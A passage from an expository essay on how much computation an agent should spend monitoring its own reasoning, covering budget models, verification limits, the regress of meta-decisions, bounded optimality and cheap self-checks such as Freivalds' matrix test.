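| 100 | 47.5% | 11.2 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 49.75% | 45.1 | 4.5% |

When benefits saturate, the ideal share of the budget for metareasoning rises at first, peaks at about 15 percent, and then falls as the budget grows. The time spent on metareasoning keeps increasing, roughly in proportion to the square root of the budget. An agent with a very large budget should therefore do more metareasoning than one with a small budget, but devote a smaller share of its thinking to it.

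Self-monitoring can bring a large benefit even when it takes a small share of the computation, so that share can be a poor measure of its importance. The ideal split in this model doesn't depend on *k*, so it also applies to a problem a hundred times harder, with k = 0.001. Given 1,000 seconds, the agent reaches a quality of 0.837 if it spends 4.5 percent of its time on metareasoning, compared with 0.632 if it spends none.

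*Ideal Reformulation of Belief Networks* (Breese and Horvitz, 1990) reports quickly diminishing returns in an actual program. A belief network represents how uncertain facts, such as diseases and symptoms, affect one another's probabilities. A program can answer questions about a network much faster if it first sorts the facts into suitable clusters, but searching for good clusters also takes time. Breese and Horvitz generated random networks of 30 facts and compared two policies. Under the first, the program accepted the first set of clusters that a good search method found. Under the second, it kept checking whether another half second of searching was likely to save more time than it took.

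Continuing to check often worked better than accepting the first clusters, especially when delay reduced an answer's value enough for an occasional big improvement to matter. It did marginally worse when the value declined slowly, and the two policies did equally well under deadlines. This was because the first clusters were usually so good that further search added little. An agent gains less from metareasoning when its default method is already good.

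### When the agent doesn't know how much monitoring will help

The calculations so far assume that the agent knows *k* and *l*. This is a lot of self-knowledge for an agent that is still deciding how much to examine itself. Callaway and colleagues list a similar limitation of their own method, which needs an exact model of the agent's computational architecture.

An agent that misjudges *l* can perform worse. If the agent with 10 seconds believes that *l* is 0.02 when it is really 0.005, it will spend 2.5 seconds on metareasoning and reach a quality of 0.570, when it could have reached 0.632 with none. Its overconfidence in its own monitoring creates a trade-off with performance that a better-informed agent would avoid.

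An agent can do better by accounting for its uncertainty about *l*. Suppose *l* is equally likely to be 0, which makes metareasoning useless, or 0.04. The average is still 0.02, but if the agent has to fix its plan in advance, the best amount of metareasoning falls from 2.5 seconds to about 1.6, and the expected quality is 0.658 instead of 0.675. The best amount is lower because the time lost if metareasoning is useless would reduce quality more than the same amount of extra progress would raise it.

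The agent can do better if it monitors its metareasoning. Suppose half a second is enough to tell whether the metareasoning is working. If it isn't, the agent stops and spends the remaining 9.5 seconds solving, which gives 0.613. If it is, the agent continues metareasoning up to the ideal 3.75 seconds and reaches 0.790. The average is 0.702, which is higher than the agent would get if it knew for certain that *l* was 0.02.

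Breese and Horvitz's half-second checks work on this principle. The program estimates how long the solution would take with the best clusters found so far, and uses statistics from earlier networks to predict how much another half second of searching might reduce that time. They warn that an evaluation requiring a lot of computation can take more time than it saves. Russell and Subramanian say that choosing computations optimally is often harder than solving the original problem.

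The agent may also be uncertain about the world. Godara and Alemán (2024), in *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning*, model an agent that repeatedly chooses between gambles with unknown chances of paying out, whereas most models of human metareasoning assume that people know the odds and only have to work out what to do about them. The agent can think ahead before each choice, with a fixed penalty for each step of thought. They prove that its best policy never includes thinking that leaves its next choice unchanged. Planning for situations further ahead is wasteful, because most of them will never arise and the agent can think about the others when they do. The proof covers only this kind of gamble and a fixed penalty per step. It doesn't apply to an agent that examines its methods once to use them better on many later problems.

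### Monitoring that chooses the next step

In Horvitz and Breese's model, the agent does its metareasoning first, which makes all later solving faster. Metareasoning can also help without making any step faster, by directing the agent to the steps that matter most. How often the agent should check its work during a run is a separate question.

Callaway and colleagues give an example in which both kinds of work come out of the same budget. A tornado is approaching, and an emergency manager has 24 hours to decide which cities to evacuate. Evacuating a city costs 1, while failing to evacuate one that the tornado hits costs 20. She has one supercomputer, which can simulate the tornado's effect on one city at a time. If each simulation takes t<sub>sim</sub> hours and choosing which city to simulate takes t<sub>MR</sub> hours, the number of simulations she can run is

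n = T / (t<sub>MR</sub> + t<sub>sim</sub>), rounded down.

Choosing which city to simulate took their program a few thousandths of a second, but they counted it as 3.6 seconds to be safe. With 15-minute simulations, this leaves time for 95 simulations instead of 96, but the program can direct those 95 to the cities where a result is most likely to change the decision, instead of dividing them equally. Choosing in this way led to better evacuation decisions for every simulation length they tried, with both 10 and 30 cities.

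In further tests, choosing which simulation to run remained worthwhile as long as running a simulation took substantially more computation than choosing one. The 24 hours don't include the time the program spent beforehand learning how to choose. Leaving out that time is fair if the program will face many tornadoes, since it can spread the learning time over all of them.

### Monitoring that catches errors

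Monitoring is often meant to catch mistakes. A theorem prover that rereads its proofs may avoid submitting a bad one, though it won't write the next one any faster. This kind of monitoring needs a different model because a check can be wrong.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analyses an agent that makes *N* independent attempts at a problem, checks each one, and hands in a random one of those that pass. If none passes, it hands in nothing, which counts as a failure. Let *a* be the chance that an attempt is correct and passes the check, and *s* the chance that it passes at all. The agent then succeeds with probability

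(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)<sup>N</sup>).

The first factor is the chance that a passing attempt is correct, and the second is the chance that at least one attempt passes.

Suppose only 30 percent of the prover's attempts on some hard theorems are sound, and a rereading passes 90 percent of sound proofs but also 20 percent of faulty ones. Then the share of attempts that are sound and pass is a = 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the share that pass is s = 0.27 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. Suppose also that a rereading takes half as much computation as an attempt, and that we measure the budget in attempts.

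With a budget of 1.5, the prover can write one proof and reread it. It then succeeds 27 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent if it submits the proof without rereading, because rereading leads it to reject some sound proofs. With a budget of 3, it can write and reread two proofs, and it succeeds 43 percent of the time. Without rereading, it could write three proofs but couldn't tell which to submit, so it would still succeed only 30 percent of the time. Monitoring again helps only above a threshold budget, though now it helps by selecting among attempts. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) measured a similar crossover in language models in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, where checking gave worse results at small budgets and better results at large ones.

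As the budget grows, the prover's success rate approaches a limit. At a budget of 15, the prover can write and reread ten proofs, and it succeeds 65.5 percent of the time. Writing more proofs can't raise that rate above a/s, which is 65.9 percent, because some of the proofs that pass will always be faulty. To do better, the prover needs a more accurate check. If a rereading with twice the computation passed only 10 percent of faulty proofs, a budget of 15 would cover only seven attempts, but the prover would succeed 75 percent of the time. At a budget of 3, however, the prover could make only one attempt with the more thorough rereading, and it would succeed 27 percent of the time.

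In this example, the ideal share for monitoring rises with the budget, from nothing to a third and then to half. When improvements in speed saturated, the ideal share eventually fell. Whether a mind with more computation should use a larger share of it for monitoring therefore depends on what limits its results. If it lacks good candidate answers, extra computation should go mostly into solving, and if it can't tell good answers from bad ones, more should go into checking.

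Rereading the same proof several times is not a reliable substitute for a better check. Iyengar shows that taking a majority vote of repeated checks can even lower the ceiling, because a faulty proof that looks convincing once tends to look convincing again. Suppose a quarter of the prover's faulty proofs are convincing, with an 80 percent chance of passing any single rereading, and the rest never pass. A single rereading then passes 20 percent of faulty proofs, and the ceiling is 65.9 percent as before. With a majority vote of three rereadings, the pass rate rises from 90 to 97 percent for sound proofs and from 20 to 22.4 percent for faulty ones. The rate for faulty proofs rises proportionally more, so the ceiling drops to 65.0 percent. With unlimited rereadings, every convincing faulty proof would pass, and the ceiling would be 63.2 percent.

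## Does deciding how much to monitor lead to an endless regress?

Choosing how long to think is itself a decision, and making it well takes thought. Horvitz and Breese treated the time spent choosing how to divide a budget as a small constant, and Hacking thought a scientist could treat it as negligible, but neither showed that this is always safe.

Suppose the theorem prover has to decide how many of its 100 steps to spend on checking. It could guess, or it could spend some steps estimating how often its proofs contain mistakes and how many of those a check would catch. Then it has to decide how many steps to spend on the estimate. If it calculates that too, it has to decide how many steps to spend on the calculation, and so on at every level. Lin (2014) observes that in daily life people do stop at some level, and takes the *regress problem* to be explaining what makes it rational to stop.

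Whether the levels use up the budget depends on how quickly the number of steps falls from one level to the next. If the estimate takes 10 steps, choosing its length takes 1, and each further level takes a tenth of the one below, then infinitely many levels take about 11.1 steps in total. If every level takes 10 steps, ten levels use up the budget before the prover starts the proof.

The other worry is that the prover's decisions may lack justification. If it stops at the third level and follows a habit there, every decision below that level rests on a habit it never examined.

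### Close choices take the longest

The physicist Edward Fredkin noticed that the more equally attractive two options are, the harder it is to choose between them, even though the choice matters less. An agent that thinks until it is sure will therefore spend most of its time on its least important decisions.

Suppose the prover has two proof methods that each work about half the time, and it can test them on practice theorems to find out which works more often. If one method proves 20 more theorems in every 100 than the other, about 50 trials of each are enough to make the expected gap twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. If the gap is only 2 in 100, the prover needs about 5,000 trials of each. That is a hundred times as much work, even though choosing the worse method would lose only a tenth as many proofs.

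The regress returns if the prover tries to spend less time when less is at stake, because the size of the gap is unknown until the prover has run the trials. Estimating the gap beforehand is another task whose length the prover has to choose.

Suppose the prover always runs 50 trials of each method and then uses whichever did better. This crude rule works surprisingly well, and with it the prover never has to work out how long to deliberate. The prover will often choose wrongly when the gap between the methods is small, but rarely when it is large. Whatever the gap, it proves on average at most about 1.7 fewer theorems in every 100 than if it always used the better method.

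### Does the regress ever settle?

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that intelligent action can't always require prior planning, because the planning would have to be intelligent too, and so would need planning of its own. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, replies that an infinite regress doesn't refute a theory by itself. Game theorists often assume that all players know the rules, know that the others know them, and so on forever, and nothing absurd follows. Mongin considers a regress of decisions harmless if the recommendation stays the same at every level above a certain point.

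Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, proved that one version of the regress settles. In one of his examples, an agent can take either $100 or a sum that is nothing if a particular 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent can choose at once or first test the number on a computer. It may not know how long the test would take, so it could buy a book of algorithms to find out, but it may not know whether the book is any good. Each new option adds uncertainty, along with further options for resolving it.

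Let A be the set of basic actions, here the two sums of money. For any set of options O, let G(O) be the set the agent has once we include every way of resolving its uncertainty about the options in O. The regress is then the sequence A, G(A), G(G(A)) and so on. Lipman looked for a *fixed point*, a set of options for which

G(O) = O.

Such a set already contains every way of thinking about its own members, so the agent can only take the option that seems best.

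Going through levels 1, 2, 3 and so on forever doesn't always produce a fixed point. The agent could follow a procedure that starts with a computation about level 1, continues with one about level 2, and keeps moving up a level without end. No finite level contains this procedure. Lipman therefore continues the sequence past the finite levels, using the infinite numbers of set theory, and proves that it eventually reaches a fixed point. He also shows that the finite levels are enough for an agent with limits like those of a real machine. Each computation must have finitely many possible results, and there must be caps on the number of steps and on how many aspects of the agent's uncertainty one computation can address.

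The proof assumes that adding new options doesn't change how the agent sees the old ones. It also takes the agent's impressions as given, however wrong they are, and shows that a fixed point exists without showing how to find it. The economist modeling the agent goes through the levels, not the agent. The theorem therefore supports economists who assume that a limited agent picks the best procedure it can see, but it doesn't give the agent a way to control its thinking. Lipman adds that no procedure can resolve the agent's uncertainty about that same procedure, so the agent always has some doubt left.

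Mongin reaches a less comforting result with a simple model adapted from his 1988 work with Walliser. In the model, a firm sets its output after learning the wage rate. Its best output is 100 units when wages are low and 60 when they are high. The firm pays programmers to work out its output, and a rule that gives the best output in each case takes more programming than a rule that sets the same output for both.

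If wages are low, the firm would do better with the rule "always produce 100" than with the flexible rule, because it gets the same output with less programming. If wages are high, it would likewise do better with "always produce 60". But the firm then has to select the right fixed rule for each wage. That selection has two possible results, so it also takes extra programming, and a fixed selection would be better at the next level for the same reason.

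Mongin assumes that, at every level, rules with more distinct decisions cost more. He proves that the sequence of best rules then never settles, unless the best output is the same at every wage. He presents this as an argument against equating optimisation with rationality, but concedes that it isn't an impossibility theorem. The regress could behave quite differently if the wage didn't affect the costs at every level. A firm can end the regress by optimising up to some level and then keeping the rule it has, though by Mongin's standard it has then stopped optimising.

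The regress can keep changing the firm's method without ever changing its output. If all single-output rules cost the same, the firm makes 100 units at low wages and 60 at high wages, whatever level it stops at.

### How hard is it to choose well?

Even one level of metareasoning can require a lot of computation. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm studied three problems that most metareasoning systems have to deal with in some form.

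Their results use standard classes of difficulty. A yes-or-no problem is in *NP* if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An *NP-hard* problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. An *NP-complete* problem is both NP-hard and in NP. *PSPACE* is the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and a *PSPACE-hard* problem is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe that no method can quickly solve every case of an NP-hard problem.

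One of the three problems is how to divide thinking time among several tasks. In Conitzer and Sandholm's example, a newspaper company has from midnight to 5 a.m. to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and it knows exactly how much each hour of computing will save in each city. The company saves the most by spending three hours on one city and two on another. If it had six hours, it would save the most by spending all six on the third city. This problem is NP-complete, even though the company can predict the results of its computing perfectly.

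Another problem is deciding which option to evaluate next. Suppose a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at three different sites, or not dig at all, and it has time for only some of the possible tests. In this example, it should test for silver first. If it finds silver, only gold would be better, so it should test for gold next. If it doesn't, it should test for copper, which is worth less than gold but much more likely to be there. Deciding which option to evaluate first is NP-hard, even if each option needs only one test and turns out to be worth −1, 0 or 1.

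The remaining problem is choosing which tests to run to identify one's situation. Suppose a robot comes to a gap that could be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. If it has time for only one test, it should check whether it is indoors, but if it has time for two, it should first drop something into the gap and listen. The best first test therefore depends on how many more the robot can run. Choosing the best tests is NP-hard even when the situation completely determines the result of each test, and PSPACE-hard in general.

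These results concern exact answers in the worst cases, as problems become large. If NP-hard problems can't always be solved quickly, as is commonly believed, then no method of metareasoning can always be both optimal and fast. But typical cases may still be easy, and nearly optimal answers may be easy to find. There are only 45,451 ways to divide 300 minutes among three cities, and a computer could try them all in an instant. Even for a thousand cities, a standard method that adds one city at a time would need only about 45 million comparisons. This problem becomes hard only when the number of time steps is enormous.

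It is also easy if each extra hour on a city saves less than the hour before, because the company can then keep giving the next hour to whichever city would benefit most. Conitzer and Sandholm caution that returns usually don't diminish throughout, since many algorithms need a set-up period before they improve anything. They say their results aren't an argument against metareasoning, and suggest looking for methods that are usually fast or approximately optimal. They also suggest using meta-metareasoning to control the metareasoning, which would be the next level of the regress.

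### Judging whole programs

The main reply to the regress is to drop the requirement that each deliberation be the best possible. Russell and Subramanian object that type II rationality, as they read it, demands the best sequence of computations for each decision, however hard that sequence is to find. They argue that as long as we consider only a single decision, it is hard to see how an agent could justify settling for a slightly worse sequence that is much easier to find.

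*Bounded optimality* compares programs instead. For a machine M, let L<sub>M</sub> be the set of programs it can run, and let **E** be the range of situations it may face, each with its probability. If V is the average score that a program *l* achieves when M runs it in those situations, a bounded-optimal program is

l<sub>opt</sub> = argmax<sub>l ∈ L<sub>M</sub></sub> V(l, M, **E**),

which means a program with the highest average score.

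A program's score reflects all the time it spends thinking about its own thinking, at every level, so a program that takes too long choosing how to choose scores lower. A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one must have the highest score. For a chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory, there are 2<sup>2<sup>26</sup></sup> possible programs. So a best program exists despite the regress, though finding it may be hopeless.

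Judging programs this way also changes the conclusion about Mongin's firm. Suppose low and high wages are equally likely each year, the wrong output loses 10, the flexible rule costs 3 a year to run, and a fixed rule costs 1. In any single year, the right fixed rule would have cost 2 less than the flexible rule. But to work out which fixed rule is right, the firm would have to do the same work the flexible rule does. If it keeps one fixed rule for many years, it loses an average of 1 + ½ × 10 = 6 a year, compared with 3 for the flexible rule.

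Russell and Subramanian illustrate bounded optimality with a machine that sorts letters by zip code. The next letter may arrive at any moment, and the machine must then act on the best reading it has so far. It can run small neural networks that are quick but inaccurate, or larger ones that are slower but more accurate. Its designer works out the best sequence in advance, with quick networks first so that the machine has some answer if the next letter comes early. In simulations with about six letters a minute, the best sequence did about 7 percent better than the best single network, without using more computing power. If the time between letters is fixed and known, a single network is best. The machine does no metareasoning as it sorts, because its designer did the metareasoning when choosing the sequence.

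Finding a good program can take far more computation than solving any single problem with it. But the designer does this work once, and the agent benefits every time it runs the program. If finding a good monitoring policy takes a million steps and the policy saves 5 steps per theorem, the savings equal the search effort after 200,000 theorems. Evolution can do this search for animals, and training can do it for machines. The designer still has to decide how long to search, so the regress remains, but it moves to a stage where far more computation may be available and a merely good answer is still useful.

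### Good methods that lead to bad choices

A program with the best average score will still make some poor decisions. Thorstad calls this the problem of *rational irrationality* and discusses it alongside the regress in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (2022). In his example, a satisficer's requirements for a hotel room include a price under $150 and a location within five miles of a conference. She rejects an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and later books one that barely meets her requirements. Her method was sensible because comparing every hotel would have taken too long, but on reflection she would probably reject the room she booked.

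In 1921 the economist Frank Knight accepted the paradox, writing that when thinking takes more effort than it is worth, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". Most later writers on bounded rationality have followed Simon, who counted behaviour as rational if appropriate deliberation produced it. By that standard, the satisficer's booking is rational.

Thorstad objects that this lumps together things we should judge separately. He uses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. They could avoid such errors by never trusting a quick answer, but then they would have to work through many easy problems where the quick answer is right. Their policy for when to trust quick answers may therefore be reasonable, even though their reasoning about the bat and ball is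 poor. If so, an error that a check would have caught is weak evidence that someone checks too little. To show that they do, we would need to know how their policy performs across many problems.

Thorstad also thinks a solution to the regress should do more than prove that it settles. It should specify which decision problem a limited agent faces, show that the problem usually has a rational answer, and make it plausible that real agents face that problem. He doubts that real agents face the infinitely many levels in Lipman's proof, because each level takes much more effort to solve than the one before, while the benefits soon shrink. Bounded optimality seems more plausible in this respect, since an agent that follows a ready-made policy only has to deal with the problem it currently faces.

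### Learning when to think

An agent can also learn a policy through practice. Callaway and colleagues point out that the full benefit of a computation lies between the benefit of doing a single computation and then deciding, and the benefit of having perfect information, both of which are easier to estimate. Their program estimates the value of a computation as a weighted mixture of quantities like these, minus a weighted penalty for doing the computation. It only has to learn the weights, which it does by trying different ones and keeping those that lead to good results.

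They tested the program on problems small enough that they could calculate the best possible policy. In one test, it had to pick one of several gambles and could simulate them first, though each simulation slightly reduced its score. The learned policy scored 0.654 on average, which was 99.1 percent of the best possible score. A policy that looked only one computation ahead scored 0.60, and one that always thought for as long as it could scored 0.20. In another test, the program only had to decide when to stop thinking, and its score was never more than 5.2 percent below the best possible. The results show that an agent can control its thinking well without solving the metareasoning problem afresh each time, but they don't show that learned policies stay this close to optimal on large problems.

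Metareasoning is also easier if the agent has fewer ways of thinking to choose from. In *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?*, Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2017) found that the best number depends on how variable the environment is and how much computation metareasoning takes. When two are best, one is fast but error-prone and the other is slow but accurate. This matches "dual-process" theories in psychology, which divide human thinking into a quick system and a careful one.

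### When the policy no longer fits

A ready-made policy can fail when the agent's circumstances change. The prover in the earlier example was 70 percent confident in its proofs and did best by rereading them up to twice when each rereading subtracted 1 point. That policy earns about 4.5 points per proof. If other theorems become more valuable, so that each rereading subtracts 5 points, the same policy loses about 2.7 points per proof, while handing in proofs unchecked would earn 1.

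Callaway and colleagues found that the right policy can depend heavily on the penalty for each computation. In their test of when to stop thinking, they weighted two benefits, that of the next computation and that of perfect information, to match the true value of a computation as closely as possible. When the penalty was 0.001, perfect information had the larger weight. When it was 0.1, perfect information had no weight, and only the benefit of the next computation mattered.

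One program can sometimes work well in many environments. Russell and Subramanian describe a "universal" program that first runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, then for four, and so on. When time runs out, it uses the best answer it has. If a specialised program needs *t* seconds, the universal one will have an answer at least as good within 4*t* seconds, because each round is twice as long as the one before. On a machine four times as fast, it therefore does at least as well as the specialised program, whatever the deadline. But this requires a lot of extra computing power and protects the agent only against changes in how much time it has. If different answers become correct, the universal program will be just as wrong as the programs it runs.

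For other changes, the agent has to notice that its policy has stopped working. Russell and Subramanian's results on learning assume that the mix of situations stays the same, which they acknowledge is too restrictive. They expect an agent without room for a program that would stay the best to have to "rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete".

This is a form of self-reflection, and it adds another level to the regress, but that level can run rarely. The prover could keep a running average of its scores and review its rereading policy only when the average falls well below normal. If a review uses computation worth 50 points and leads the prover to stop rereading, the prover gains about 3.7 points per proof and makes up the 50 points within 14 proofs. More levels needn't add much computation either. If each level runs once for every 100 runs of the level below and uses ten times as much computation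 per run, all the higher levels together add only about 11 percent to the computation used by the lowest.

The prover still depends on an unexamined rule that tells it when to hold a review. If nobody notices its faulty proofs for years, its average won't fall, and it will keep a bad policy. It could add a check on this rule, but the check would follow another unexamined rule. So no finite agent can have perfect control over its own thinking, however much computation it has. But control is still useful if it improves the agent's results more than spending the same computation on the task would. Rules as simple as "reread twice" or "stop after 50 trials" can do that with very little computation.

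## How cheap can self-monitoring be in principle?

A prover that could predict its own behaviour would not need a rule about when to review its methods. Before starting on a theorem, it would work out whether its 100 steps would lead to a proof, and skip the theorem if not. In general, exact self-prediction like this takes about as much computation as doing the work, though some other kinds of self-knowledge take almost none.

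### Predicting one's own behaviour

Suppose a forecaster could take any program and report, within 1,000 steps, whether that program will answer "yes" in its first million steps. Someone could then write a program, Contrary, that runs the forecaster on Contrary itself, answers "no" if the forecaster reports that Contrary will answer "yes", and answers "yes" otherwise. Contrary finishes in slightly more than 1,000 steps, well within the million, so the forecast is wrong. Logicians call this a *diagonal argument*.

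The argument works only if Contrary has time to run the forecaster and then answer. If the forecast took more than a million steps, Contrary would still be running the forecaster when its million steps ran out, and the forecaster could correctly report that Contrary doesn't answer "yes" in time. So a forecaster that is right about every program must sometimes take about as long as the computation it forecasts.

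The *time hierarchy theorem*, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved in 1965, makes this a general result about computation. Its modern form concerns Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Let f(n) and g(n) be two time limits for problems of size *n*. Suppose a machine can work out the limit g(n) within about g(n) steps, and f(n) × log f(n) grows more slowly than g(n). Then there is a yes-or-no problem that some program can solve within a constant multiple of g(n) steps but no program can solve within f(n) steps. Some long computations therefore have no shortcut, so there is no general method for skipping to the outcome of a long computation.

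Many computations have shortcuts. A program that adds the numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time takes about *n* steps, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same result in a few. The theorem also concerns exact answers for every case, so it doesn't rule out the prover learning that it usually fails on certain kinds of theorems.

Few agents try to falsify their own forecasts the way Contrary does, but a milder version of the problem is common. Suppose the prover forecasts that it will spend its remaining steps on induction and fail. It switches to another method because of the forecast, which makes the forecast false. The prover can avoid this by forecasting what would happen *if* it continued with induction. The induction routine doesn't receive this forecast as input, so the forecast can't change what the routine does. Metareasoning needs only conditional forecasts like this one, and rough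 ones are often accurate enough.

### Knowing one's own code

Contrary has to give the forecaster a full description of Contrary, and such a description might seem impossible for a program to contain. If a program contains its own text, that text must contain the text again, and so on. Stephen Kleene's *recursion theorem* of 1938 shows that there is no such obstacle. Take any computable procedure *h* that receives the text of a program and an input *x*. The theorem states that there is a program *e* for which

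e(x) = h(e, x) for every input x.

In other words, a programmer can write any program as if it had its own code in front of it.

A program can reconstruct its own code by storing one half of the text and using it twice, as in this instruction: Print two copies of the following, the second in quotes: "Print two copies of the following, the second in quotes:". Anyone who follows the instruction writes out all of it, including the quoted part. The time this takes a program depends on the length of its code, not on the problem it is working on. If it takes a million steps, it uses half of a budget of two million steps but only a millionth of a budget of a trillion.

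A program can also keep track of its running time with very little computation. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a machine that counts its own steps in binary. Adding one to the count occasionally changes many digits, as when 0111 becomes 1000, but half the time it changes only one, and the average is less than two.

Neither kind of self-knowledge is enough for the program to predict what it will eventually do. Contrary has its complete code but still can't use it to predict its own behavior correctly in time.

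### Checking an answer without redoing the work

The prover usually needs to check something narrower than its whole future, such as whether the result it has just produced is right. Checking a result sometimes takes far less computation than producing it. In 1977, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a famous example, a test of whether the product of two matrices (square tables of numbers) is correct.

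Suppose a program has to multiply A and B, whose correct product is AB:

| A | B | AB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 2 | 5 6 | 19 22 |
| 3 4 | 7 8 | 43 50 |

Suppose a system multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, and returns a table C with 51 in place of 50. One way to test C is to choose a random column *r* of 0s and 1s and compare A(B*r*) with C*r*. If C is the true product, the two must agree.

With r = (1, 1), Br is (5 + 6, 7 + 8) = (11, 15). Multiplying A by this gives (1 × 11 + 2 × 15, 3 × 11 + 4 × 15) = (41, 93). But Cr is (19 + 22, 43 + 51) = (41, 94), so the test detects the error. With r = (1, 0), both sides equal (19, 43) and the test misses the error. Of the four choices of r, the two that end in 1 detect the error.

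If the arithmetic is exact, the test never rejects a correct product, and it catches a wrong one at least half the time. When the product is wrong, some row of AB − C contains a nonzero number. Whatever the other entries of *r* are, at most one of the two possible values for the entry that multiplies this number can make the row add up to zero, so at least one value reveals the error. Twenty independent tests all miss an error less than once in a million times, as long as *r* is random and independent of C. Repetition helps here, unlike in the earlier example of a prover rereading a convincing but faulty proof, because no wrong product can pass for more than half of the possible choices of *r*.

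A single test gives the same reliability if each entry of *r* is a random whole number from 0 to 1,048,575. At most one of those values can hide the error, so the test has less than a one in a million chance of missing it.

### How much the check saves

For tables with *n* rows, this single test takes 3n² multiplications and the schoolbook method of multiplying the tables takes n³, so the test needs 3/n as many. In the 2-by-2 example, the test takes 12 multiplications and the schoolbook method takes 8, so the program would do less work by multiplying the tables again. With 1,000 rows, the test adds only 0.3 percent to the number of multiplications.

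Faster ways of multiplying reduce this advantage. Their speed is limited by the *exponent* of multiplication, the smallest power of *n* that the number of operations can approach as *n* grows. The schoolbook method has exponent 3, and Volker Strassen reduced it to about 2.81 in 1969. Many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2, the same as for Freivalds' test, in which case checking would have had hardly any advantage over the best method on large tables. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4. The proof also shows that, for every size *n*, a method built from ordinary arithmetic operations needs at least n<sup>9/4</sup>/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions aren't counted (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*).

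Dividing 3n² by this minimum gives 6/n<sup>1/4</sup>, which limits how large the test can be relative to any such method:

| Rows | Test's multiplications, as a share of the schoolbook method's | Highest possible share of any method's |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 190% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 107% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 60% |
| 100 million | 0.000003% | 6% |

Checking is thus certain to take fewer multiplications than solving once there are about 1,300 rows. In practice, checking takes less computation even with far fewer rows, because nobody can use the methods that come close to 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an explicit method of this kind and describes its hidden constants as "enormous".

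Freivalds' test checks an answer without examining how the program produced it, so using it once is barely self-monitoring. But a program that tests all its matrix products and counts the failures also measures its own reliability. If 12 of its last 1,000 products failed, its recent error rate is about 1.2 percent, and it can check whether the failures have something in common.

### Programs that check themselves

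Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan generalised the idea in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Their *program checker* takes a program, an input and the program's answer, and it may also run the program on other inputs. If the program is right on every input, the checker must pass the answer with probability as close to 1 as one likes. If this particular answer is wrong, it must report a fault with equally high probability. If the answer is right but the program is wrong elsewhere, the checker may do either. Not counting its calls to the program, the checker must also take much less time than known ways of solving the problem, so it can't simply solve the problem itself.

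One of their examples concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if relabelling the points of one can turn it into the other. Suppose a program outputs that graphs G and H are not isomorphic. The checker secretly flips a coin to pick one of them, shuffles its labels, and runs the program to test whether the result is isomorphic to G. If the program is reliable and the graphs are not isomorphic, it will answer "yes" exactly when the checker picked G. If the graphs are isomorphic, the shuffled copy looks the same whichever graph it came from, so the program can match the coin only by luck. If the checker repeats this test 20 times, a wrong answer has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing every time.

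If the program's answer is instead that the graphs *are* isomorphic, the checker uses further questions to work out which point matches which, then compares the lines directly. In both cases it tests one answer by whether the program's other answers are consistent with it. This is much closer to self-monitoring than Freivalds' test is, and it requires no knowledge of how the program works.

The checker can still take a large share of the available computation. Twenty rounds mean running the program 20 more times on graphs of the same size, so a program with time for only five runs can't use the full check. The checker adds little work beyond those runs. Freivalds' test doesn't rerun the program it checks, so its share of the computation can shrink almost to nothing.

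### Where nobody knows a cheap check

A formal proof is easy to check because each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Hutter (2002) estimates in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that checking a proof of *l* bits takes on the order of l² steps. Checking every possible proof up to that length multiplies this by about 2<sup>l+1</sup>. For a 100-bit proof, checking takes roughly 10,000 steps, and finding it by brute force might take more than 10<sup>34</sup>.

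The prover's failures are much harder to check than its successes. If it reports that a theorem has no proof shorter than 100 lines, it has no short evidence to offer. Neither does a program that reports that no shorter route through a thousand cities exists, or that no setting of a thousand switches meets a list of conditions. Nobody knows a quick check for all claims of this kind. Blum and Kannan's method doesn't clearly help, since they left open whether the NP-complete problems have checkers in their sense.

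By late November 2026, nobody had proved that finding solutions to NP problems is harder than checking them (P ≠ NP). If P = NP, a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, and can also quickly check claims that no solution exists. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, wrote in October that OpenAI's hundreds of new results in mathematics and computer science brought the P versus NP question no closer to an answer. Seven weeks later, after more such results, Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, felt that a proof was "not far". Matrix multiplication is unusual in now having a proven gap between checking and solving.

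Nor is there any known test for problems without a precise specification, such as whether a mathematician should spend ten years on a theorem.

### Setting aside a fifth of the budget

The checks so far catch faulty answers. An agent may also want to know whether it is using a good method, and whether a faster one exists. Hutter designed a program, here called M, that never stops investigating this question while it works. M starts with a specification of the problem, usually a slow program known to be correct, and runs three processes side by side:

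- With 10 percent of its time, M goes through all possible proofs. Whenever one establishes that some other program always gives the same answers as the original and never exceeds a stated time limit, M adds that program to a list.
- With another 10 percent, it calculates the time limits of the listed programs for the input at hand.
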